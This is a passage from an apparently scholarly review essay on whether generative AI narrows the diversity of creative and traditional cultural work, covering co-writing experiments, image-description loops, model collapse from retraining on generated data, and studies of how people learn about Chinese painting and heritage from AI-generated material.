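The published text labels the last figure as reviewing, but the same passage also reports 0.214 for reviewing, so the label must be a mistake. Reviewers made almost no difference because the AI revisers mostly did not follow their advice. Revisers made the most difference because they made the final changes, but their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four. Planning combined high ratings with fairly high diversity.

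Drafts written by people began with about as much variety as drafts written from human plans, but lost more of it in later AI revisions. A coding of the all-human and all-AI chains suggests why. People often removed parts of a story or changed their purpose, while the AI mainly reworded or elaborated what was there. Two all-AI chains given the same prompt both produced a story about a researcher for whom a conscious machine makes up for the loss of his daughter.

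Diversity also fell in the all-human chains, by 0.11 between the first draft and the final version. In one case, this was because a reviser changed an eccentric story to fit the prompt more closely.

If these results carry over to craft, a batik maker who designs the pattern herself and uses software to tidy the lines would keep more of her tradition's variety than one who chooses among finished patterns. The lacquer tool described earlier would be less favourable to variety, because a language model suggested the motifs and so did much of the planning.

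### Rewards and instructions

People in a paid experiment may accept an AI's first suggestion because they want to finish, while an artist who needs to stand out has reasons to reject it. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether such differences in incentives matter. In one trial 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of the participants in each trial could use GPT-5 mini as they liked. The researchers offered some participants a bonus for being more original than others and the rest a bonus for technical quality.

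Jo and Raghavan measured similarity in several ways and accounted for pairs sharing authors. In 19 of 28 comparisons, works written with AI were significantly more similar than works written without it. The AI's first drafts were much more alike than the final versions, so people removed much of the similarity by editing. Rewarding originality made the AI users' pitches significantly more diverse on six of seven measures. The effect on stories was mostly in the same direction but not significant. Even with the reward, AI users' work was less diverse than the work of people writing without AI.

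The reward for originality seems to have worked by making people keep less of the AI's text. In the camera trial, the typical participant took 87% of the final wording from the AI when the bonus was for quality and 67% when it was for originality. In the story trial, participants who kept little AI text wrote stories about as diverse as those of people without AI. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so the problem may not fade as users become more skilled. But this comparison was not randomised, so experience may not be the cause.

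To explain the general pattern, Mikeda argues that regular users get better at steering AI and polishing its output, because they see the results at once, but get little practice in judging whether somebody else would have produced the same thing. Each user then behaves sensibly, but the group loses variety that benefits everyone. Her paper presents a theory and no new data. The theory would predict less convergence where makers regularly see each other's work, as in a workshop or at a festival.

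The wording of a request can matter as much as a reward. Inoshita and colleagues took 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American Electoral College and had GPT-5 mini rewrite each one in three ways. One prompt simply asked it to improve the essay. Another asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs. The last told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. A different model, GPT-5, then scored all the essays for several features of structure, from 1 to 5. The measure of homogenisation was

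1 − (variance of scores after rewriting ÷ variance before)

so 1 means that all variation has gone, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that variation has increased.

The value for cohesion, the quality of the links within and between paragraphs, was between 0.68 and 0.78 with every prompt. The simple request to improve the essay raised the average cohesion score of the least cohesive third from 2.09 to 4.07, and that of the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. For depth of argument, the two vague requests reduced variation by about half, while the detailed one increased it by nearly 90%. With every prompt, the number of viewpoints varied more from essay to essay after rewriting.

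These changes in scores don't measure how similar the essays are to each other. Two essays can both score 4 for cohesion and argue opposite cases, and few teachers would object if cohesion varied less because fewer paragraphs were badly connected. Some of the added variation may reflect a low starting point, since the original essays averaged only 1.62 for viewpoints and most had little room to differ. Although the paper's title is a question about student thinking, no student used AI in this study. It tested what a model does to finished essays when nobody edits the result.

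### Artists on a sharing platform

Experiments can't show what happens when artists use a generator for months on work they care about. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) studied this using data on more than four million pictures by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website. It compared artists before and after they adopted image generators, and against artists who hadn't. Adopters produced 25% more pictures, and each view became 50% more likely to earn a "favourite" from another user.

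Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of a picture's subject and visual style separately. Among artists who adopted AI, the average novelty of subjects fell over time, but the most novel subjects became more novel. In visual style, both the average and the most novel work became less novel. This combination of some newer subjects and less distinctive styles is worrying for a tradition such as ink painting, where subjects have stayed much the same for centuries and painters distinguish themselves largely by their brushwork.

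The artists chose whether to adopt AI, so those who did may have been changing anyway. Novelty also differs from average distance between pairs, because it compares a picture with earlier ones. The study covers early generators, and its artists worked in digital media for an online audience. A potter who uses a generator only to sketch ideas might show a different pattern, because clay and glaze would still add variation.

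### From short tasks to traditions

Together, these studies make it likely that people who rely heavily on one AI system for finished work will produce more similar work. They are weaker evidence about traditions, because the people in the experiments were mostly strangers who wrote for a few minutes, with no teacher, no customers who knew the form and no reputation among other makers. Each of these influences could strengthen or weaken the effect. For instance, buyers who know a ceremonial cloth may refuse a generic pattern.

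Experiments also count any fall below the unaided group's diversity as a loss, but similarity within a tradition can be deliberate, as it was among Wang Mian's followers. Practitioners may value small differences within strict limits. Software that measures the general meaning of a text or picture could miss these and record large differences that practitioners consider trivial. Nguyen and colleagues showed that their measure matches ordinary people's judgement about hypotheses, but this check would need to be repeated with weavers or painters before anyone used such a measure on their work.

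A single figure for diversity also can't separate variety within a tradition from differences between traditions. Cowen drew the same distinction for societies. Suppose two traditions have equally many works, and pairs of works differ by 0.4 on average within a tradition and by 0.8 across traditions. The formula for a mixed population then gives a total of 0.6. AI could reduce this total by making works within each tradition more alike or by making the two traditions more alike.

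| | Distance within each tradition | Distance between traditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Both drift towards a shared default | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Each shrinks to its own clichés | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The total falls by the same amount in the middle and last rows. In the middle row, each tradition is as varied as before, but the traditions are harder to tell apart. In the last row, they are as distinct as ever, but each has narrowed to a stereotype. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one occurs may depend on how people phrase their requests. The assistant that Indian writers used had no information about their nationality and suggested pizza and Christmas. Image systems that are given the name of a country often fill the scene with national symbols instead. A weaver who asks for "a pattern" could be steered towards the shared default, while one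 who asks for "a traditional Batak pattern" could be steered towards the cliché.

Of the experiments described here, only the one by Agarwal and colleagues measured both kinds of variety, and both fell. The Indian writers who used AI in that experiment spent an average of three minutes on each task. A closer test would follow practitioners of two traditions for months, with some using a generator, and have other practitioners sort the results.

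## Whether rare styles disappear as generated work is reused

People often reuse generated work to make more of it. Someone may have software describe a picture and then draw a new one from the description, or edit the same picture several times. Both processes change only the picture, not the models, so anyone who kept the original can go back to it. Developers may also train a new model on generated work, and a style missing from that work may then be missing from everything the new model makes. The evidence on each process is different, although public discussion often treats them all as a single problem of AI "feeding on itself".

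### From picture to description and back

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They started with 100 one-sentence scenes, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and ran each at seven temperatures, which control how random the descriptions are. This gave 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

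One run began with a prime minister poring over papers about a fragile peace deal, passed through a library with people reading, and ended in a luxurious red room with nobody in it. The average cosine distance between a run's final description and its starting prompt was about 0.85 to 0.87. The starting prompts were about 0.90 from one another, so a final description was only slightly more similar to its own starting prompt than to another run's.

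Many runs also ended with similar scenes. Software sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, cathedral interiors, palatial rooms, city streets at night and pastoral villages. The researchers call these pictures "visual elevator music". Like Midjourney's default images, they can result from very different prompts.

The count of 12 groups depends heavily on the sorting method. The method puts every description into some group, and a few groups are very broad, such as natural landscapes and animals. When the researchers sorted the 100 descriptions from each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups, even though one part of a collection can't contain more kinds of picture than the whole. The main text doesn't give the average distance between the final descriptions, which would show directly how much variety the loop removed.

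The researchers repeated the test with 16 pairs of models, and the pictures again ended in clusters. The choice of model to describe the pictures accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the meaning changed from round to round, while the choice of image generator accounted for only 0.2%. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which details the description keeps. A 50-word description of Wang Mian's plum scroll would have little room for the brushwork, the poem and the hermit. The researchers acknowledge the word limit may have strengthened the effect. Their instruction to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have encouraged the dramatic lighting.

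An earlier experiment with other models did not find shared motifs. Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, started from 60 photographs of people, elephants, trains, apples, toilets and fire hydrants. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of up to 1,000 tokens and DALL-E 3 drew from them, until each run had 40 pictures. The original subject remained in 68% of runs at round 10 and in 40% at the end. Fire hydrants vanished much sooner than people. But pictures from different runs did not become more alike, and they were not all bland. In one run, a child with a frisbee on a beach turned into robed figures gathered beneath a glowing mandala and a sky full of planets.

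Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. The image comparison that Conde and colleagues used gave two images of almost identical bathrooms a similarity of only 0.51, so it could easily miss a shared theme. But their comparison of the words in the descriptions also found no convergence, and the longer descriptions and different models could explain the disagreement equally well.

Other loops have had different results. Kühr's artwork *Patterns that Connect* often arrived at "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink". In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found that the people in the pictures became younger and, in pictures of emotions, more often female-presenting. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, some of the runs that Hintze and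 colleagues extended to 1,000 rounds settled on one generic motif, then suddenly switched to another after several hundred rounds.

All of these loops lose the starting subject, and the loss takes many rounds to become severe. The fall to 68% in ten rounds is about 4% per round, so after three rounds roughly nine in ten pictures would still show their main subject. Finer details presumably disappear faster. But a single round can be enough when the describing model doesn't recognise the subject, as when software turned the mosque of Djenné into a sand castle.

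Drift is also not inevitable if the original remains available. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), one model describes a target picture and another tries to redraw it over several turns. The pictures came closer to the target when Gemini 3.1 generated them, but stayed about as close or got worse with GPT-Image-1.5.

### What happens when somebody is choosing

In *‘Visual elevator music’*, Elgammal (2026), a computer scientist who studies AI and creativity, sees the experiment by Hintze and colleagues as evidence of cultural stagnation, which he says is "already happening". He argues that much of online culture already passes through similar pipelines. Software summarises pictures as text, turns text into pictures and ranks the results, while people often pick from AI-generated options instead of starting from scratch. He reasons that if the pull towards the familiar appears without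 any retraining, retraining can only strengthen it.

He concedes that most people don't ask AI systems to describe and redraw their own pictures endlessly, and that a caption loses detail whoever writes it. A more important limit on his conclusion is that no person chose or rejected a picture at any point in the experiment. Someone who wanted a worried prime minister would have thrown out the empty red room and tried again.

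Someone who knows a tradition could help its details survive repeated redrawing by choosing which versions to keep. Suppose each redrawing has a 70% chance of keeping some detail, such as the black disc on a mridangam. If nobody checks, the disc has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of surviving five rounds. Now suppose a drummer looks at four versions in every round and keeps one that has the disc if there is one. The chance that at least one version has it is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%, so the disc survives all five rounds about 96% of the time. If the person choosing doesn't know the drum and picks whichever version looks nicest, the disc's chance of surviving may be no better than 17%.

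Elgammal also states that the systems strip away detail "even with human guidance", but the experiment can't support this because it had no human guidance. Studies of people writing with AI are more relevant, and they found that editing removed much, but not all, of the similarity in the AI's drafts. His worry is therefore reasonable for automated pipelines and for users who accept the output unedited, but much less so for a workshop where people know what a pattern should look like.

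Stories and images also change when people pass them along. Hintze and colleagues compare their loop with the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people retold stories from memory one after another and the stories became more like what the tellers found familiar. Conde and colleagues mention Albrecht Dürer's 1515 woodcut of a rhinoceros, which he made from a written description and a sketch without having seen the animal. Artists copied his inaccurate version for more than a century. Folk tales have always passed through such chains, but their tellers had different habits and their listeners could object, whereas the experimental loops used the same two models in every round and had no such listeners.

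### Five edits to the same picture

Editing might be safer because the model works from the picture itself rather than a description. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Ismaila and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five openly available editing models and pictures of subjects such as food, clothing, houses and rituals from China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers told each model to change a picture so that it represented, for example, traditional clothing in Nigeria, and repeated the instruction on the result until they had made five edits.

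Seventeen people then judged pictures of a country they knew well, with two judges for India and three for each of the other countries. They saw the starting picture beside the results of the first, third and fifth edits, in random order. They rated each picture from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much this average changed from the starting picture to the fifth edit.

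| Country | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Average of the other four editors |
|---|---|---|
| China | −2% | −63% |
| India | +1% | −26% |
| Kenya | −1% | −21% |
| Korea | +2% | −60% |
| Nigeria | −10% | −67% |
| United States | −8% | −66% |

These averages come from the scores for individual editors. The accompanying discussion gives India's average fall across all five editors as 49.5%, but the individual scores give an average of about 20%.

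Automatic scoring did not detect the decline. A standard measure of how well a picture matches its prompt rose by 0.7% on average over the five edits, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the edits were harmless.

The combined score doesn't show how much of the fall was cultural, because it also drops when a picture becomes blurred or garbled. The United States did about as badly as Nigeria, which suggests that general damage played a large part. Cultural detail did suffer in the worst cases. One editor's Nigerian pictures ended with a combined score of 1.14, and since neither rating can be lower than 1, their average for cultural representation was at most 1.28. But a badly damaged picture can't represent any culture well, so even this low rating doesn't show that the editor replaced Nigerian details with foreign ones.

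Seo and colleagues found better evidence of that in a separate test, where two of the editors restyled pictures from one country in the manner of another. The editors often changed the colours or added national symbols but left local clothes, buildings and signs wrong. They also kept American scenes photographic but tended to turn scenes from other countries into drawings or paintings.

Stable Diffusion's nearly flat scores could mean that it protected cultural details or that it changed very little. Either way, the results show that the loss depends on the tool. The test also differs from ordinary use, since few people would repeat the same instruction five times after getting a result they liked. Anyone who does need several changes would do better to keep the original file and make each new attempt from it.

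### How retraining can lose a style

Model collapse is the deterioration of generative models when each one trains on the output of an earlier one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. Rare things disappear in the early stage, and by the late stage the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The early stage matters more for traditions, because a model can still pass most tests during that stage.

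Suppose that a collection of 100 textile pictures contains one example of a rare weave. A model learns the proportions perfectly and generates 100 new pictures, and developers train the next model on those alone. Each new picture has a 1% chance of showing the weave, so the chance that none of them shows it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a training set contains no examples of the weave, the next model has none to learn from, and neither does any model after it. A set might contain two examples by chance, but the following set may contain one and the set after that none. The weave has about a 53% chance of having disappeared after two rounds and 73% after five. Shumailov and colleagues show that a style with a starting share of *q* eventually disappears with probability 1 − *q*, which is 99% here.

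The loss in this example comes entirely from sampling, because no model is biased toward common weaves. Larger sets therefore delay it, and with a million pictures it would take a very long time. But if each model were biased toward typical work and produced the rare weave only half as often as it appeared in the training data, the weave's share would fall from 1% to 0.03% in five rounds, whatever the size of the set. Strong guidance could have this kind of effect.

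To test the process on text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new version on text from the one before. Later versions predicted real articles less well and produced more of the text to which the first version assigned high probability, along with some strange text that the first version would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the decline was minor. However, they also trained those versions for twice as many passes through the data, which may explain some of the difference.

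Varied material seems to degrade sooner. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) retrained image models from scratch using only pictures generated by their predecessors. Handwritten digits remained readable but became repetitive, while photographs of different kinds of objects turned into textures and blobs of colour within five rounds.

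### Keeping the originals

Developers don't normally delete their old data before training a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two procedures. In one, each round's generated data replaced all the earlier data, and in the other it was added to that data. For small language models trained on children's stories, the error grew from round to round when data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated.

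A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. When generated data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so *n* rounds add *n* times as much. When data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and round *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*². The total is then proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.65, however many rounds there are.

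Some details can be lost even when the average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. A tradition's distinctive details may disappear in the same way.

In the weave example, the weave stays in the data as long as developers keep the original 100 pictures. But if they add nine more sets of 100 that all happen to lack it, its share falls from one picture in 100 to one in 1,000. A model may then learn too little about the weave to reproduce it.

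Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is, partly because they define "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to a complete loss of variety. They argue that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of old data, but accept that the loss of rare material is a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so this is not an independent assessment of it.

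Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic. They describe collapse as generally irreversible and report that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. They also find that rare patterns fade first, but that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls real human data the standard remedy and adds that relying on a few sources of generated data makes a model more fragile than drawing on many. As of late 2026, there is fairly broad agreement that real data is the remedy, but not on how large the problem is.

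None of these retraining experiments used traditional art or a leading commercial generator. The accuracy tests show no sign of a general collapse so far. OpenAI's 2025 model drew the mridangam far better than older models did, even though generated pictures were already plentiful online. But a model can get better at drawing well-known objects while losing some of the variety within a tradition, and those tests would not have detected that loss.

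The remedy also depends on how much real material a tradition has. Suppose a collection contains a million photographs of popular styles with 100,000 generated imitations, and 500 photographs of a rare style with 5,000 imitations. About 90% of the whole collection is real, but only about 9% of the pictures of the rare style are. Developers who check only the overall proportion would miss this. Watermarks and other labels could help them exclude imitations, but somebody would still have to photograph and describe enough of the real work.

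### How much generated work people take in

Alarming figures about generated work usually measure supply. Almost half of the pictures on Adobe Stock were AI-generated by May 2025, and Elgammal writes that AI now writes more new web articles than people do. Neither figure measures how many people saw the pictures or read the articles.

In music, AI-generated tracks make up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, published in October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for 1–3% of streams. That share overstates the audience, because up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% were also fraudulent in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would be 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

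Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so its figures don't measure listeners' taste alone. A service that promoted AI tracks might report a much larger share of streams. Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of streams is also uneven, because uploads are a day's new music, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of famous songs. Most new tracks by human musicians probably get few listeners too. Buyers elsewhere have been more receptive to AI work, as on the stock-image marketplace where sales of images made without AI fell after AI images arrived.

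Generated music's share of listening is the better guide to whether audiences and musicians absorb it, because a track that nobody plays can't change what listeners expect from a folk song. Its share of the available tracks matters more for retraining, because a program that collects training data can copy an unplayed track as easily as a hit. This may not hold if developers filter the data by popularity or origin.

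People see some generated work without choosing to. There are anecdotal reports that AI-generated menus and shop signs are replacing hand-made ones, which would affect what passers-by see of local lettering and decoration. Printed signs were replacing painted ones long before image generators, so measuring how much AI has added to this trend would require repeated counts in the same streets.

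## What people learn about a tradition from generated versions

For some people, a generated menu, poster or video will be their closest contact with a tradition. Critics fear that generated versions teach wrong or shallow meanings, and that easy results remove the reason to learn a skill. Either could be true without the other. For example, a student who sees flawless generated pictures of plum blossom might decide there is no point in learning to paint, while clumsy pictures might prompt someone to take lessons.

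The evidence needed depends on what people are supposed to learn. A quiz can easily check knowledge of symbols, such as what plum blossom stands for. A test of trained judgement, the ability to tell a sound example from a faulty one, has to show people examples and see how they sort them. The only real test of bodily skill, the control of a brush, needle or wax pen, is to have people do the work by hand. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A museum guide may explain a plum painting well without being able to paint one, and an embroiderer may stitch a motif perfectly without knowing what it means.

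### Labels for 16,315 paintings

Wu and colleagues built InkIdeator for designers who want to use ideas from Chinese painting in a poster or book cover. They first interviewed ten people, ranging from an 86-year-old painter with more than fifty years' experience to design students with no training in Chinese painting. The interviewees looked to older paintings for symbols, emotion, composition and style. Those with little training often struggled to analyse the paintings.

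Researchers collected 16,315 pictures of Chinese paintings from 17 accounts on the social network RedNote and had GPT-4o mini label them. At first, the labels avoided the standard terms of Chinese painting. After the researchers added these terms to the instructions, the model misapplied some of them. For example, it labeled works painted with fine, careful lines as splashed ink, which is a loose, expressive technique. The researchers revised the instructions again, and three art students then checked a sample of the labels.

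| Type of label | Paintings checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 15 | 39 right, 5 wrong, 4 missed |
| Colour tones | 15 | 39 right, 1 wrong, 5 missed |
| Composition | 37 | 12 paintings right, 25 with errors |
| Brushwork | 43 | 21 paintings mostly right, 22 with clear errors |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first two count individual labels and the others count whole paintings. Still, the model was fairly reliable at naming a pine tree or a crane and poor at describing how the painter had arranged or brushed it. So a beginner could learn some symbols from these labels but would often learn the wrong thing about composition.

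InkIdeator displays the composition labels anyway because Wu and colleagues thought they could still give users ideas. This makes sense for a designer but not for a student. One participant saw a painting of cats labelled as a "C-shaped composition" and decided to arrange her flying geese the same way. Her design might be good even if the label was wrong, but she would then have a mistaken idea of what the term means.

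### Better ideas, or just an easier search?

Twelve design and art students tested InkIdeator. Each planned two Chinese-style book covers, one about environmental protection and one about aerospace, with about 35 minutes for each. They used InkIdeator for one cover, and for the other they searched the same paintings without seeing the labels and used ChatGPT and Midjourney separately. They described their ideas aloud instead of finishing a design, and two people who had taught design rated the ideas from 1 to 7 for clarity and appeal.

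Ideas developed with InkIdeator averaged 5.83 and the others 5.50 (*p* = 0.254). If the tools were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about a quarter of such experiments. With only 12 participants, the test could also have missed a moderate improvement. There was stronger evidence that participants found it easier to explore many ideas with InkIdeator (*p* = 0.004), but this was their own rating, and the researchers did not count the ideas they explored.

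The study did not measure learning, because it did not test what participants knew about Chinese painting before or after. Wu and colleagues see the fairly high marks for both sets of ideas as a sign that the paintings and AI were helpful. But all the participants used AI for both covers, so the results can't show whether AI helped more than a book or a teacher would have. The researchers recommend comparing the tool with designers' usual methods in future.

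Some of what participants liked may have given them less practice at analysing paintings. One said that without InkIdeator's labels she would have had to classify the pictures herself. Another did so when she used the version without labels, writing her own notes on the paintings. A designer with a deadline will be glad to skip that work, but a teacher might set it as an exercise to train a student's eye.

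### What trained painters noticed

Three people with training in Chinese painting compared two ways of prompting Midjourney. InkIdeator used a language model to turn the user's chosen labels into a detailed description that drew on knowledge of Chinese painting, while the simpler method used only the labels and the words "Chinese painting". The detailed prompts produced pictures that matched the labels better (4.10 against 3.73 out of 5), but the two sets scored almost the same for fitting the aesthetics of Chinese painting (3.40 against 3.42). One rater thought the heavy colours in one picture looked Western, and another said a face was so prominent that the picture resembled an illustration.

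Two college teachers, who had each taught Chinese painting for more than twenty years, also used the tool to plan their own pictures. One noticed that the houses in the background of a generated landscape stood almost in a single horizontal row. Chinese painting avoids such rows because it aims for balance without symmetry. Many viewers would probably see a pleasant village and not notice the row.

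The same teacher still found the generated pictures useful. He planned a painting of a shepherd boy playing a flute, took hints from the labels about what the boy might hold, and then painted the scene by hand in his own way. The other teacher said he hoped the pictures would surprise him rather than copy his ideas exactly. Both men had enough training to take an idea from a picture and ignore its faults.

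Wu and colleagues conclude that generative AI can be both "an amplifier and a possible distorting force" in cultural continuity. It can make a tradition easier for people to appreciate and use in their own work, but it can also spread shallow or inaccurate versions of the tradition's symbols. Such versions could reduce the tradition's artistic and educational value, especially if users don't already know the symbols. The researchers have good evidence that the labels and pictures contain errors, but they did not test whether users come to believe the errors.

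They suggest several safeguards. A tool could explain how to recognise a composition when someone points to its label, let users mark labels as wrong, or encourage them to form their own idea before asking the AI. It could also watermark its pictures or restrict downloads so fewer people use them as finished designs. The explanations seem most likely to help a learner, provided the labels are correct.

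### Watching a gathering and taking part

Literati gatherings, where Chinese scholars met to write poems, drink and play games, are harder to learn about from pictures because they depend so much on what people do together. *GatheringSense* combined AI-generated media with hands-on activities. Its main results come from 38 Chinese adults, most of whom knew little about the gatherings. One group of 23 began with AI pictures and videos, then practised calligraphy, chanted poems, played a board game and threw arrows into a pot. The other 15 did the activities first.

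Participants rated their emotional connection, understanding and aesthetic interest, and the researchers combined these ratings into a "cultural resonance" score. The score averaged 4.74 out of 7 after the pictures, 4.73 after the videos and 5.54 after the whole session. The researchers attribute most of the rise to the activities. But the averages include 15 of the 38 people who did the activities before seeing the pictures, so they don't show a simple progression from watching to doing.

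People also felt closer to the gatherings afterwards. Their average rating rose from 3.00 to 4.66 on a scale that represents closeness with pairs of overlapping circles. The increase was about 2.1 points among those who began with the hands-on activities and 1.35 among those who began with AI, so starting with the activities may work better. But everyone saw the AI pictures and videos at some point, so the study can't show whether they added anything to the activities.

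These ratings measure how well people felt they understood a gathering, not whether they knew its rules. The researchers also cite the words that participants associated with literati gatherings as evidence of deeper understanding. Many participants wrote specific terms, such as "literati" instead of "people". But both groups did this task after reading short descriptions of gatherings and before seeing any AI media or trying any activity, so their answers can't show what the media or activities taught them.

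The researchers also simplified the tradition themselves. To save time, they replaced Go, an ancient strategy game, with five-in-a-row, which people can play on the same board. One participant said that the players' politeness gave him a sense of *li*, the Chinese idea of proper conduct, though he did not learn to play Go.

An enjoyable experience is not always instructive. When the researchers asked 42 adults about features for future versions, 62% were indifferent to guidance on cultural knowledge, while about 60% classed taking part in rituals as an attractive feature. An exhibition designed around these preferences could be very popular without teaching visitors much about the tradition.

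Other projects have similar limits. *Cognitive load, prior knowledge, and sustained learning intention* concerns AI explanations in a digital exhibition on Mawangdui, a group of Han dynasty tombs in southern China. It measures whether people intend to continue related learning. That intention may lead a visitor to take a class later, but it doesn't show what they have learned. In *Navigating New Territories in Cultural Preservation through AIGC-Assisted Storytelling* (Meng and Sheng, 2025), students explore UNESCO-listed sites in Suzhou and retell their stories with AI tools. Any improvement in their understanding of the sites may come largely from the visits.

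### Learning with someone who already knows

People may learn more from generated objects when someone is there to correct the errors. In *From Remembering to Shaping* (Yang, Nah and colleagues, 2026), 18 people worked in pairs to build a central Shanghai street in virtual reality. They described buildings aloud, a researcher typed in their words, and AI turned the descriptions into 3D models. All participants had spent at least three years in the city, whose local style, Haipai, mixes Chinese and Western architecture.

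The researchers write that the AI handled this mixture poorly and produced "Chinatown" aesthetics. In the case they describe most fully, a student asked for a building that combined Chinese and Western styles and got lanterns, exaggerated upturned roof brackets and a lot of red. She said it looked like a building from the underworld and called it "too Western". She came from Russia, so people can spot a cliché about a culture they weren't born into. But someone who had never been to Shanghai might have accepted the lanterns as typical.

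Another participant thought of Shanghai mainly as a city of skyscrapers and couldn't picture the style of the French Concession, a district under French control from 1849 to 1943. Her partner generated a building in that style, led her around it and pointed out its roof and windows. She said it was like walking into her partner's memory. She plausibly learned about the style from the generated building, and her partner could have rejected one that looked wrong. But nobody checked the building against real ones, so she may also have picked up mistakes her partner missed.

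The AI's output sometimes changed what people were trying to make. One pair asked for a building with a cat-shaped neon sign on the roof, got only the sign, and liked it so much that they made neon the theme of their street. Yang and colleagues worry that in such cases the output begins to shape people's memories instead of representing them. This matters little when the street is imagined, but a pupil trying to reconstruct a real street could learn false things about it.

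People can also learn by correcting AI output. According to a summary by the website OwnYourAI, 25 people with experience in art or design worked in seven groups to make short AI videos about Dunhuang, a site in north-western China known for its Buddhist cave paintings. AI reportedly made the work faster but created a need for repairs, so the creators became fact-checkers and editors. Someone who has to find out what a figure in a mural should be wearing may learn a good deal, but only after noticing that the generated clothes are wrong.

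A lesson beforehand could make such errors easier to notice by giving people more to compare the generated pictures with. In *Gen-Diaolou* (2026), students heard about the history of the Kaiping diaolou, fortified tower houses in southern China, before generating pictures of them. They then raised concerns about authenticity and how little control they had over the pictures.

### Errors that beginners can and cannot see

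Beginners notice some mistakes. In *GatheringSense*, adults complained that people in the videos threw arrows and played instruments in ways that made no physical sense, and children asked why water was floating. Viewers can spot such errors without knowing anything about Chinese culture, but they need that knowledge to see what is wrong with a row of houses that could exist but that a trained painter would avoid painting.

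Physical errors may protect beginners by making them distrust a video. One adult got only a rough impression from the videos and dismissed the details as "AI bugs". A video with fewer of these obvious mistakes could therefore mislead more people.

Beginners may also judge a picture by whether it looks traditional. Participants found ink-wash pictures the most helpful for understanding the gatherings and cartoons the least helpful. One said the traditional styles matched the impression they already had of people in ancient times. But a generator can give almost any scene an ink-wash look, even one full of errors.

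*Synthetic Authenticity and Audience Trust in AI-Generated Intangible Cultural Heritage*, an analysis of two Chinese projects that includes interviews, also found that audiences placed more trust in content with traditional visual features, an expert voiceover and a clear statement that AI had made it. An expert's voice is good evidence of accuracy only if the expert has checked the pictures. The AI label could also reassure viewers even when developers add it to make them cautious.

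People who practise a craft can judge more than its style. In *Cultural Erosion or Innovation?*, by Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 18 artisans judged AI-generated patterns for Huayao cross-stitch, a Chinese embroidery tradition. The artisans still found problems with the cultural meaning of patterns whose style had improved.

Experts can be wrong, and some of their judgements are matters of taste. A rater who had studied Chinese painting accepted the odd pairing of leopards and pigs in one of InkIdeator's pictures as a symbol of harmony between predator and prey. Another expert said that a single brushstroke could combine so many techniques that nobody could define it precisely.

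All this makes it likely that beginners miss some errors that experts see, but these studies don't measure how many. One participant, an 18-year-old who had studied Chinese painting for three years, thought that InkIdeator understood its styles well, while the trained raters gave its pictures middling marks. But they were judging different pictures. A proper test would show beginners and experts the same set, including some pictures without errors. The score could be

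discernment = share of faulty pictures flagged − share of correct pictures flagged

Suppose the set has ten faulty pictures and ten correct ones. A beginner flags eight of the faulty pictures and seven of the correct ones, for a score of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. An expert flags eight of the faulty pictures but only one correct one, for a score of 0.7. The beginner flags most pictures, faulty or not, but would seem as skilled as the expert if the set contained only faulty ones.

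It would also help to test the same people on traditions they know and traditions they don't, since some people are more observant than others. *I Recall the Past* (He, Su and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of comparison, asking 20 people to make pictures of both familiar and unfamiliar heritage sites.

### When the result comes easily

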